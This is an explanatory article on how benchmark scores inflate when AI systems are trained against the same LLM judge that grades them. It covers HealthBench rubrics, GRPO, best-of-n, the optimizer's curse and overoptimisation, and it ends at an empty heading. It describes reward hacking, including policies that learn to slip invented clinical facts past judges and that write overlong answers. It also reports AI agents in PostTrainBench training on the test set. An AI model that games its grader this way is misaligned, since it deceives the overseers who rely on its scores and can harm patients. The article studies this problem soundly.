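# Benchmark scores inflated by training on the grader

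## Benchmarks scored by a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers and companies compare AI systems. Many benchmarks have an answer key, and a short program checks each answer against it. Others have no key, and a second AI model scores each answer. Anyone who can run that second model can also train a system to get higher scores from it. The benchmark result may then rise because the system has become better at the task, or because it has picked up habits that this particular scoring model rewards. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two in language models, machine translation, speech and image generation.

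Most language-model benchmarks still use answer keys. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match. A language model judged answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks and was the only scoring method in 3.1%. Human raters scored answers in 13.0%. The review predates the recent wave of benchmarks built around detailed marking schemes, so the shares using a model judge are probably higher today.

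### Prompts, outputs, grader, aggregation

A program can grade school arithmetic by comparing each answer with the one right number, but this doesn't work for a question like "what should I know before I start insulin?" Many replies would serve the patient well, in different words and in a different order, and an expert's reference answer is just one of them. Physicians could read every reply, but they would have to do it again for each new version of each system, whereas a model can read them all overnight.

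A model-graded benchmark has four parts: the prompts, the tested system's outputs, a grader (the model or formula that scores each output), and a rule for combining those scores into a headline number, usually by averaging them. Changing the grader changes the headline number even if every output stays the same.

### Kinds of grader

The oldest automatic graders are formulas. BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. They take little compute but miss paraphrases. A learned metric instead uses a neural network to predict human ratings. COMET, a metric for translation, is typical. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes it as a multilingual encoder that turns the source sentence, the translation and a reference translation into vectors, and a small network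 that maps those vectors to a quality score. COMET is trained on human judgments from past rounds of WMT, a yearly translation competition, where annotators either rated a translation on a continuous scale or marked its individual errors.

Some graders learn from choices instead of ratings. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. A model trained this way is the classic reward model, but the term now covers any model whose score serves as the training signal in reinforcement learning, whatever data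 it learned from.

The most flexible grader is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to score or compare outputs. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), sorts judging schemes by how finely they divide the verdict. In a holistic scheme, the judge gives one overall judgment, as in the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. In an analytic scheme, it scores several dimensions separately, and in an atomic scheme, it answers small yes/no questions about quality. Atomic schemes usually use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met.

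Rubrics seem to make judges better. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges of various sizes pairs of medical answers, one that practitioners had approved and one that the researchers had altered. With the rubric in the prompt, judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often, and the smallest judges improved most.

### Scoring one answer

HealthBench is a prominent rubric benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 unique criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The UK AI Security Institute's library of ready-made tests includes a version of HealthBench, and the documentation, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, contains a worked example.

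In that example, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. Six criteria apply to the reply, two of them negative. Reply A's marks in the table come from the documentation. Reply B is a hypothetical weaker answer that ignores her fear of needles and invents a clinical fact.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
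|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | +5 | met | met |
| Gives safety-monitoring instructions | +7 | met | met |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | met | not met |
| Recommends consulting a clinician about doses | +4 | met | met |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | not met | met |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 | not met | not met |
| **Points earned** | | 22 | 8 |
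| **Score** | | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, here 5 + 7 + 6 + 4 = 22. Negative criteria are not in the denominator, so they can only lower a score, and a reply that met only the two negative criteria would get −10/22, or −0.45. The benchmark then averages the scores over all conversations and clips the average to between 0 and 1. The judge grades each criterion in a separate call, given the conversation, the criterion and instructions for the format of its verdict, so one conversation can take ten or twenty calls.

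These scores depend on the judge's yes/no marks. If the judge overlooks the invented fact in Reply B, the penalty disappears and the same text earns 16 points, which doubles its score to 0.73.

Different judges give different scores. The original HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as judge, while the UK version in Inspect Evals uses the smaller gpt-4o-mini by default. On the full set of conversations, Inspect Evals reports 0.22 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, against 0.16 in OpenAI's paper, and 0.32 for GPT-4o in both. GPT-4o's lead shrinks from 16 points to 10, probably because the judges differ. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, used Google's Gemma-4-31B, which was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on the 34 criteria that HealthBench applies across many conversations. No single constant converts one judge's scores into the other's,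 and the project compares models only under the same judge.

LLM judges can still be useful. *MeditronFO* also compared Gemma-4-31B's marks with physicians' marks on 29,511 judgments. The judge's macro F1, a measure of agreement that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, was 0.698, compared with 0.672 between physicians. By this measure, the model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. But the check used a fixed collection of answers, and no system had trained against Gemma-4-31B to produce them. A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be easy to fool with answers optimized for high scores.

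Companies give these scores a lot of weight. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases from clinicians' work. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes it in a wider set of medical tests, reports its length-adjusted score because the length of a reply can influence automated grading. OpenAI launched the benchmark alongside a chatbot for clinicians, which scored 59.0, while physicians' written answers scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* pointed out that OpenAI had built the test and run its own models on it. This is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the grader, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask whether it did.

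### From grader to reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three usual steps for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, the model in training, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, had a small open model write 16 answers to each medical or scientific prompt, and gpt-4o-mini scored each one. The score is the only feedback the policy gets on an answer, so training reinforces whatever raises the score.

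A grader and a reward model both take a prompt and an output and return a number. Some graders need a third input, such as a reference translation or a rubric, but a developer can supply that during training as easily as during a test. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) defines a rubric score as the weighted sum of the criteria that an answer meets, and lists three uses for the same formula: evaluating answers, selecting training data and rewarding a policy.

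*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a position paper, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do essentially the same job, since both take generated content and return a judgment of its quality. Gehrmann sees scope as the main difference, because metrics tend to specialise while reward models have to cover many tasks. Researchers were already using metrics as rewards in the 2010s, when they trained translation and summarisation systems directly on word-overlap scores and sometimes got disfluent text that scored well. BLEURT, a learned metric from 2020, was evaluated in a public comparison of metrics and then tested as a reward model the following year. *Remedy* (2025) builds a translation metric with reward-modelling methods, uses it to train translation systems, and reports consistent gains.

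Researchers who build metrics and those who build reward models rarely cite each other. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works those papers cited for words such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. A keyword search is crude, but the publication venues also suggest a divide. Reward-model papers cite mostly machine-learning venues, while metric papers spread their citations more evenly.

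He also gives an example of the harm the separation can do. On a hard translation test designed for reward models, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, the metric did much worse than GPT-4o, at 59% against 77%. The test's designers had not tried any translation metric as a baseline.

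He recommends sharing methods but keeping the models separate, and cites Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### One model in both roles

When the same model supplies the reward during training and the score on the benchmark, the policy is trained on the standard later used to judge it, so it is unclear what the score still measures. This differs from benchmark contamination, where test material leaks into the training data, because the policy need never have seen a test question.

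Gunjal and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini both to reward their policies and to grade them on HealthBench. Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, deliberately used GPT-4.1 for both, so that a mismatch of judges would not handicap reinforcement learning, the rival to their own method. Reinforcement learning still achieved little. On held-out HealthBench conversations, one model rose from 0.169 to 0.193, a second stayed flat at about 0.27, and a third fell from 0.141 to 0.116. Each result comes from a single run, but they are a reason not to assume that training on a grader will always inflate a score, or even raise it.

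When the score does rise, a second grader can be used to check for inflation. The training grader is the one that supplied the reward, and a held-out grader is one that played no part in training. The evaluator-specific gain is the part of the score rise under the training grader that does not appear under held-out graders. In the Reply B example, if the policy learns to phrase invented facts so that the training grader misses them, the reply's score rises from 0.36 to 0.73. A held-out grader that still detects the invented facts gives 0.36 as before, so the whole rise is evaluator-specific.

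The held-out grader might miss the invention too. Both graders would then give 0.73, and the evaluator-specific gain would be zero, even though the patient would still be reading something false. In a shared grader error like this one, several graders make the same mistake, so exploiting it raises all their scores without raising quality.

Models used as graders seem to share many errors. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, and their verdicts matched human labels 70 to 74% of the time. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 89% of cases, whereas independent errors would have produced agreement of around 60%. If each is wrong on somewhat more than a quarter of the summaries and they disagree on only 11%, both must be wrong on at least a fifth. Some of those joint errors may be faults in the labels, since human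 raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

Part of the reason may be that judges rely on the same superficial cues. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on texts with small edits. Judges that were steady under edits that should not matter averaged 0.945 out of 1 for steadiness, but only 0.319 for responsiveness to edits that changed the quality being judged. Models that read only surface form reproduced 55 to 67% of the verdicts in five public collections, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A policy that improves the surface of its answers could therefore score higher with many judges at once, and with some human raters.

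## How a benchmark's grader enters training

A policy can learn a grader's tendencies only if the grader's verdicts influence its training. The strength of that influence depends on how much of the grader developers can access and how they use the verdicts.

### Levels of access

Developers have the most access to a grader when its weights are open, because anyone can download and run it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) scored HealthBench answers with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Many learned metrics are open too, and Tencent used one, XCOMET, in the reward for its Hunyuan-MT translation models. A developer who has the weights pays only for computing, and outsiders can't see how many of the grader's verdicts were used to train a model.

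HealthBench's official judge, GPT-4.1, is a closed model, but OpenAI lets other people's software use it for a fee through an API and has published the grading prompt and rubrics. Anyone with an account can therefore get more or less the same verdicts as the benchmark would give. The main obstacle is cost. In the reinforcement-learning runs of Bablani and colleagues, each update used 32 conversations with eight replies to each. A HealthBench rubric has about 11 criteria, so one update took roughly 2,900 verdicts.

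A cheaper model can stand in for the benchmark's own grader during training. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with HealthBench's grading prompt and compared their verdicts with physicians'. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709, while the open models Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.693 and 0.670. However, the open models gave higher scores than GPT-4.1. When Qwen3-32B answered HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, it scored 0.288 with itself as judge, 0.250 with Kimi K2 and 0.147 with GPT-4.1.

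A developer who can't run the grader may still have some of its old verdicts. Each verdict is a labelled example of whether an answer met a criterion, and a model trained on enough of them will imitate the grader. Ye and colleagues added 1,000 GPT-4.1 gradings from earlier evaluations to their training data. In their set-up, the model being trained also grades its own answers, so these examples trained it to grade. Adding them helped a model with 8 billion parameters but not one with 32 billion.

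### Reinforcement learning with a grader

Much of the recent work on rubric rewards uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. One round has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt. Lan and colleagues used groups of 16, Ye and colleagues groups of four.
2. The grader scores every output.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
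4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the woman who is scared of needles. One is as good as Reply A and scores 1.00. The other three, like Reply B, each contain an invented clinical fact and should score 0.36, but the judge misses the invention in one of them and gives it 0.73. The mean is then 0.61 and the standard deviation 0.27, so the advantages are +1.4 for the good reply, +0.4 for the misgraded one and −0.9 for the other two. If the judge had caught the invention, the misgraded reply's advantage would have been −0.6, so the error makes training encourage a reply that it should discourage.

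Only differences between scores within a group affect training. If a judge adds the same amount to every score, the result doesn't change, and the policy learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. So a lenient judge isn't necessarily a bad reward, because its errors matter only when they favour some outputs over others.

Most versions of GRPO also limit how far the policy can move. In Lan and colleagues' version, an update gains nothing from shifting the probability of a token (a word or a piece of one) more than 20% in the favoured direction, and a small penalty discourages the policy from drifting from the starting model. Ye and colleagues left out the penalty.

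### Other routes

The grader can also compare two outputs for the same prompt before training starts. A method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the preferred output more likely relative to the other. In some of this work, the model scores its own answers to build the pairs, and Ye and colleagues cite a finding that bias can then accumulate.

A simpler method is filtering, in which the developer generates several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the model to imitate it. RubricHub, a public collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics, includes the highest-scoring of six answers by GPT-5.1 for each prompt. A model trained on such data picks up some of the preferences of the grader that selected the answers. In a similar bias, called preference leakage, a judge favours models trained on the output of a model related to it.

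Developers can also use a grader to choose among checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Bablani and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best score from GPT-4.1 on 500 validation conversations, and did so for every method they compared, including those that used no judge in training. Picking a checkpoint doesn't change its weights, but the choice can affect later training. Lan and colleagues repeatedly trained trial copies of a model on different kinds of criteria, such as accuracy or completeness, and used the best-scoring copy to choose which kind to train on next. With 30% of the data used for these trials, the final score was 0.746, against 0.712 without them.

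Best-of-n sampling happens after training. The system generates n answers to each question, the grader scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This raises the benchmark score without changing the weights, but it also raises the chance that the user sees an overrated answer. If one answer in ten contains something that earns an undeserved top mark, a batch with n = 16 will contain at least one such answer 81% of the time.

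| Route | When the grader runs | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Throughout training | Yes |
| Preference pairs | Usually before training | Yes, through the pairs |
| Filtering | Before training | Yes, through the answers that remain |
| Choice of checkpoint | After training, or between stages | No, unless training continues from the choice |
| Best-of-n | Every time the system answers | No |

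A rubric can shape a system even if nobody runs the judge. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condensed a set of HealthBench's rubrics into 29 general criteria, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. They used the criteria as rewards, but they also tried putting the relevant ones into the prompt at test time, which doesn't change the weights. Bablani and colleagues' own method does change the weights. They showed the rubric to a second copy of the policy and trained the policy, which couldn't see the rubric, to match that copy's probabilities for each token. The best variants used no judge during training and scored 0.215, 0.347 and 0.213 on the held-out conversations, higher than reinforcement learning for all three models.

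### Shared judges in published work

Researchers in this area commonly use the same judge for training rewards and final scores, and they tend to disclose this in their methods sections. For example, in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team tried to improve a reasoning model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with one accepted answer each. They trained the model on 10,000 other factual questions and used the same version of GPT-4o, with SimpleQA's grading prompt, for both the rewards and the final scores. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 23.6% with GRPO and to 28.3% with their own method.

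On AA-Omniscience, a second factual benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, the same two models rose from 16.1% to only 16.7% and 18.6%. Evaluator-specific gains would produce this pattern, but AA-Omniscience also has different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the judge's effect. A SimpleQA judge is also given the accepted answer, so a wrong answer is less likely to pass on style.

The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 if the model answered wrongly or declined to answer. The grader's prompt also accepts hedged guesses, as long as they include the full answer and don't contradict it. Under this rule a guess never scores lower than declining to answer, so neither training nor the benchmark's accuracy figure favours an honest "I don't know".

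HealthBench has no separate training set, so researchers often make one by splitting it. Bablani and colleagues used 2,000 conversations for training, 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. Lan and colleagues drew 4,000 at random for training and tested on the other 1,000. In both cases the test conversations were new to the policy, but training and testing used the same judge and the same style of rubric, since physicians had written all the rubrics for the same benchmark.

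Gunjal and colleagues separated training from the benchmark more in their main experiment. They trained on about 20,000 medical prompts from other sources, with rubrics written by GPT-4o, and used HealthBench only for testing. But gpt-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. In a side experiment, they trained on part of HealthBench and compared two kinds of rubric. On 1,000 held-out conversations, policies trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and policies trained on model-written rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%. Sharing the benchmark's rubric style gave no visible advantage. The experiment can't show whether sharing its judge gave one, because both kinds of policy were trained with the same judge.

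Ye and colleagues used separate graders for training and testing. They trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard set and used GPT-4.1 to score it on the Hard ones. With a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B as the training grader, the score rose from 0.147 to 0.446. When the model being trained graded itself, the score reached 0.500, above the 0.462 they list for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 supplied no rewards in these runs, so quirks of the training grader alone can't explain most of the rise. Errors that both graders share could still contribute to it. The replies also got longer and scored lower on communication quality.

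| Study | Training grader | Judge of the final scores | Also shared | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Grading prompt | Questions |
| Bablani and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | Rubric style | 2,500 conversations |
| Lan and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | Rubric style | 1,000 conversations |
| Gunjal and colleagues, main experiment | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-4o-mini | Nothing else specific to HealthBench | All of HealthBench |
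| Ye and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, or the policy itself | GPT-4.1 | Grading prompt, rubric style | 1,000 conversations and the judge |

Sometimes training uses the benchmark's scoring formula. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took no training tasks or rubrics from HealthBench Professional and had a model write them all from a general description of the benchmark. But the reward followed the benchmark's own rule, including a length adjustment that subtracted 0.0147 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The researchers also compared the generated rubrics with the benchmark's, for example in the share of negative criteria, to check whether they were diverging. A 27-billion-parameter model rose from 0.374 to about 0.516. The higher score is from the last checkpoint of the run, which was not chosen for its score.

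Convenience is enough to explain most of these choices. A team that has set up a judge for testing can reuse it for training in an afternoon, while adding a second judge takes more code and more money. Ye and colleagues used open graders for most of their experiments to save on API costs. Deliberate gaming does happen. In PostTrainBench, where AI agents train small models to do well on a given benchmark, some agents trained on the test set. But a shared judge is not evidence of deliberate gaming, especially when the researchers report the overlap themselves. Any inflation will be the same size whether or not it was intended, because the policy gets the same rewards.

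### The case for training on the benchmark's judge

If a grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, its grades are the best low-cost estimate of what a physician would say. A developer who wants better medical answers then has good reason to train on it. Using a worse grader to keep the benchmark's grader out of training would put more errors into the reward. Mao and colleagues warn that a weaker grader may accept long but wrong answers, which the policy then learns to write.

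Imitating expert answers, the obvious alternative, has done badly. In a side experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained to copy expert answers scored 20.4%, compared with 34.8% for one trained with physicians' rubrics. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate HealthBench's ideal answers, its score on the Hard set fell from 0.199 to almost zero, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and Kimi K2 as judge.

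A shared judge also makes comparisons between training methods fairer. If one method trains against GPT-4.1 and another against Qwen3-32B, and GPT-4.1 then scores both, the second method is at a disadvantage unrelated to its merits. Bablani and colleagues matched the judges for this reason, and reinforcement learning still did worse, which strengthens their conclusion.

There is some evidence that the skills also carry over to tests without a judge. Gunjal and colleagues trained other policies on science prompts, again with gpt-4o-mini as the training grader, and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test with an answer key. Policies trained with rubric rewards scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than those rewarded with a plain 1-to-10 rating. This supports the method in general but doesn't directly validate the HealthBench scores, which came from policies trained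 on medical prompts.

I find the defence a persuasive reason to train on a good judge, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to trust the resulting score.

Using the same judge for training and evaluation can rank two methods fairly while inflating both scores, but a method that is only better at exploiting the judge's errors would win the comparison. Splitting the questions into training and test sets doesn't prevent this, because the same judge grades the policy's answers on both sets.

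The rubric itself can also be flawed, so that even a perfect judge of each criterion would pass a bad answer. Dai and colleagues tested their model-written rubrics by having one model write two replies: one that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible, and an honest one written without seeing the rubric. For nearly 99% of the rubrics, the honest reply didn't outscore the useless one by the required margin of 0.20. Physicians' rubrics may well be harder to exploit, but high agreement between judge and physicians on each criterion wouldn't reveal this kind of flaw.

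Lan and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy against Qwen3 judges of four sizes. With the smallest judge and ordinary rubric rewards, the policy scored 0.85 according to that judge but 0.63 according to Qwen3-32B. Some of that gap may come from the smaller judge's leniency, which Ye and colleagues also saw in weaker graders. When trained against Qwen3-32B instead, the policy scored 0.69 according to that judge. The improvement from 0.63 to 0.69 could be because training against a larger judge works better, or because the same judge was used for training and final scoring. Scores from a judge not used in either training run would help to tell which.

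## Why the score rises faster than the quality

A grader overrates some answers and underrates others, and many of these errors cancel out in a plain average. They stop cancelling once a developer picks or reinforces high-scoring answers, because those answers are more likely to be overrated.

### Three parts of a score

The training grader's score for one output is S = Q + C + E, where Q is the output's true quality, C is the error this grader shares with other graders, and E is the error unique to this grader. Reply B's 8 undeserved points belong to E if other graders detect the invented fact, and to C if they also miss it.

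Suppose a system writes 16 answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Assume that Q, C and E vary independently from answer to answer and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with averages of zero and variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The variances of independent terms add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the chosen answer scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the average answer.

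The share of the 2.50 that comes from quality depends on covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. If S is above its average by some amount, the expected rise in Q is that amount times Cov(Q, S) / Var(S). The same rule holds for C and E. Because the three parts are independent, the covariance of each with S equals its own variance. Q therefore accounts for 1/2 of the rise, or 1.25, while C and E each account for 0.5/2 of it, or about 0.62.

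A held-out grader's score is Q + C plus an error of its own. That error still averages zero after selection by the training grader, so the held-out score rises by 1.87. Half the apparent gain is real, a quarter is error specific to the training grader, and a quarter is error that both graders share. Treating the held-out gain as the true gain would therefore still overestimate the improvement by 50%.

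| Answers per prompt | Rise under the training grader | Rise under a held-out grader | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 |

More selection widens the gap between score and quality, but in this model it never makes the answers worse. The grader is also worth using. Choosing among 16 answers with a perfect grader would have raised quality by 1.77, and this grader achieves 71% of that gain even though its scores contain as much error as signal.

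The split depends on how much quality varies among the answers to a single prompt. A grader can agree well with physicians on a mix of good and bad answers because the differences in quality are large. Later in training, a policy's 16 answers may all be about equally good, and the same grader can become a poor guide to which is better. If the variance of Q falls to 0.25 and the errors stay as they were, only 20% of the rise in score is a real gain in quality.

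A developer can reduce E by averaging the scores of several graders, but this does not change C. Even with a very large number of graders, the real share in the first example would rise only from a half to two-thirds.

### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three investments are each worth zero, and an analyst estimates each value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that investment overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. The winner's curse in bidding is similar, because the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

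*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, explains that the choice can be sound even though the naive estimate of its value is too high. In the best-of-16 example, keeping the top-scoring answer is the right decision, but reporting a gain of 2.50 would be a mistake.

The bias doesn't depend on normal distributions. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) considers someone who estimates the cost of each possible decision from data and picks the one with the lowest estimate. In any one dataset, that estimate is no higher than the estimated cost of the truly best decision. On average over many datasets, it is therefore no higher than the lowest true cost, while the true cost of the pick can't be lower than that. The paper connects this bias to overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its training data.

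Testing on fresh questions, the usual check for overfitting, catches only some of the bias that comes from a grader, because a grader that overrates a confident tone on the training questions will overrate it on the fresh ones too.

Another remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimate is. In the best-of-16 example, this halves the rise. But the right amount of shrinkage depends on the variances of Q, C and E, and estimating those requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the graders. Human ratings are the obvious candidate, though people may share some of the graders' errors.

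### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Some statistical relationships involving the money supply had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart's law held that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a recollection reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line".

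The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is broader than Goodhart's and doesn't explain why the measure fails.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

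- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise.
- **Extremal:** selection leads to extreme cases in which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** somebody changes the measure in a way that doesn't bring the goal along.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with different goals exploits the measure.

Their simplest model of the regressional variant is the goal plus normally distributed noise, which is S = Q + C + E with C and E combined into one error. They regard this variant, the mildest of the four, as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and suggests that Bayesian reasoning is enough to correct for this variant. The other three variants can make quality stall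 or fall while the score keeps rising.

### Measuring the decline

To see whether quality falls, researchers need to know the true quality of answers throughout training, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. This "gold" grader compared pairs of answers, and they used its choices to train smaller proxy graders with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

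The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The fall is due to overoptimisation, meaning that the policy was trained to raise an imperfect score past the point where this improved the gold score.

Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of the policy's distance from the starting model. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves for the gain in gold score were:

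- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both depend on the grader. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the chosen answers are worse than the starting model's. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the peak's height. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance to that curve's own peak.

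The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, but β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. With a larger proxy, the policy could therefore move further from its starting point before its gold score peaked, and the peak was higher. More training data for the proxy also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

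Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same gain, so the same distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. A penalty on KL divergence, the standard safeguard, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links α to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, which makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score. This variant alone can't make the gold score fall if the proxy's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, as the best-of-16 table illustrates. The paper attributes the decline, and hence β, mainly to the extremal variant.

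The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because it uses the gold grader's score as the measure of quality. Any error that a proxy learned from the gold grader's labels therefore counts as quality too. In terms of S = Q + C + E, the gold score is Q + C, so real quality could have peaked before the gold score did.

### Unfamiliar outputs

A grader is trained or validated on a particular range of outputs. Its errors may be small within that range, but optimisation tends to push the policy outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to an instrument that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate.

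Answer length is a simple example. If longer answers are always better in the grader's training data, the grader may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. A policy can then keep earning more reward by writing answers longer than any in the data, even when the extra text no longer helps the reader. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

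Held-out scores can fall while the training score rises. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an image generator only on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches its caption. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen 7.3% and one held-out score had risen 6.2%, but two held-out scores designed to predict human preferences had fallen 2.8% and 4.4%. Independent errors can't explain these falls, because in the independent-error model every held-out score rises whenever the training score does. Some of the fall may be a real trade-off, since a picture can match its caption closely and still be unattractive. CLIP was also a weak grader of overall quality. It predicted people's choices between images 60% of the time, compared with 88% for the best of the four graders.

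### Errors with heavy tails

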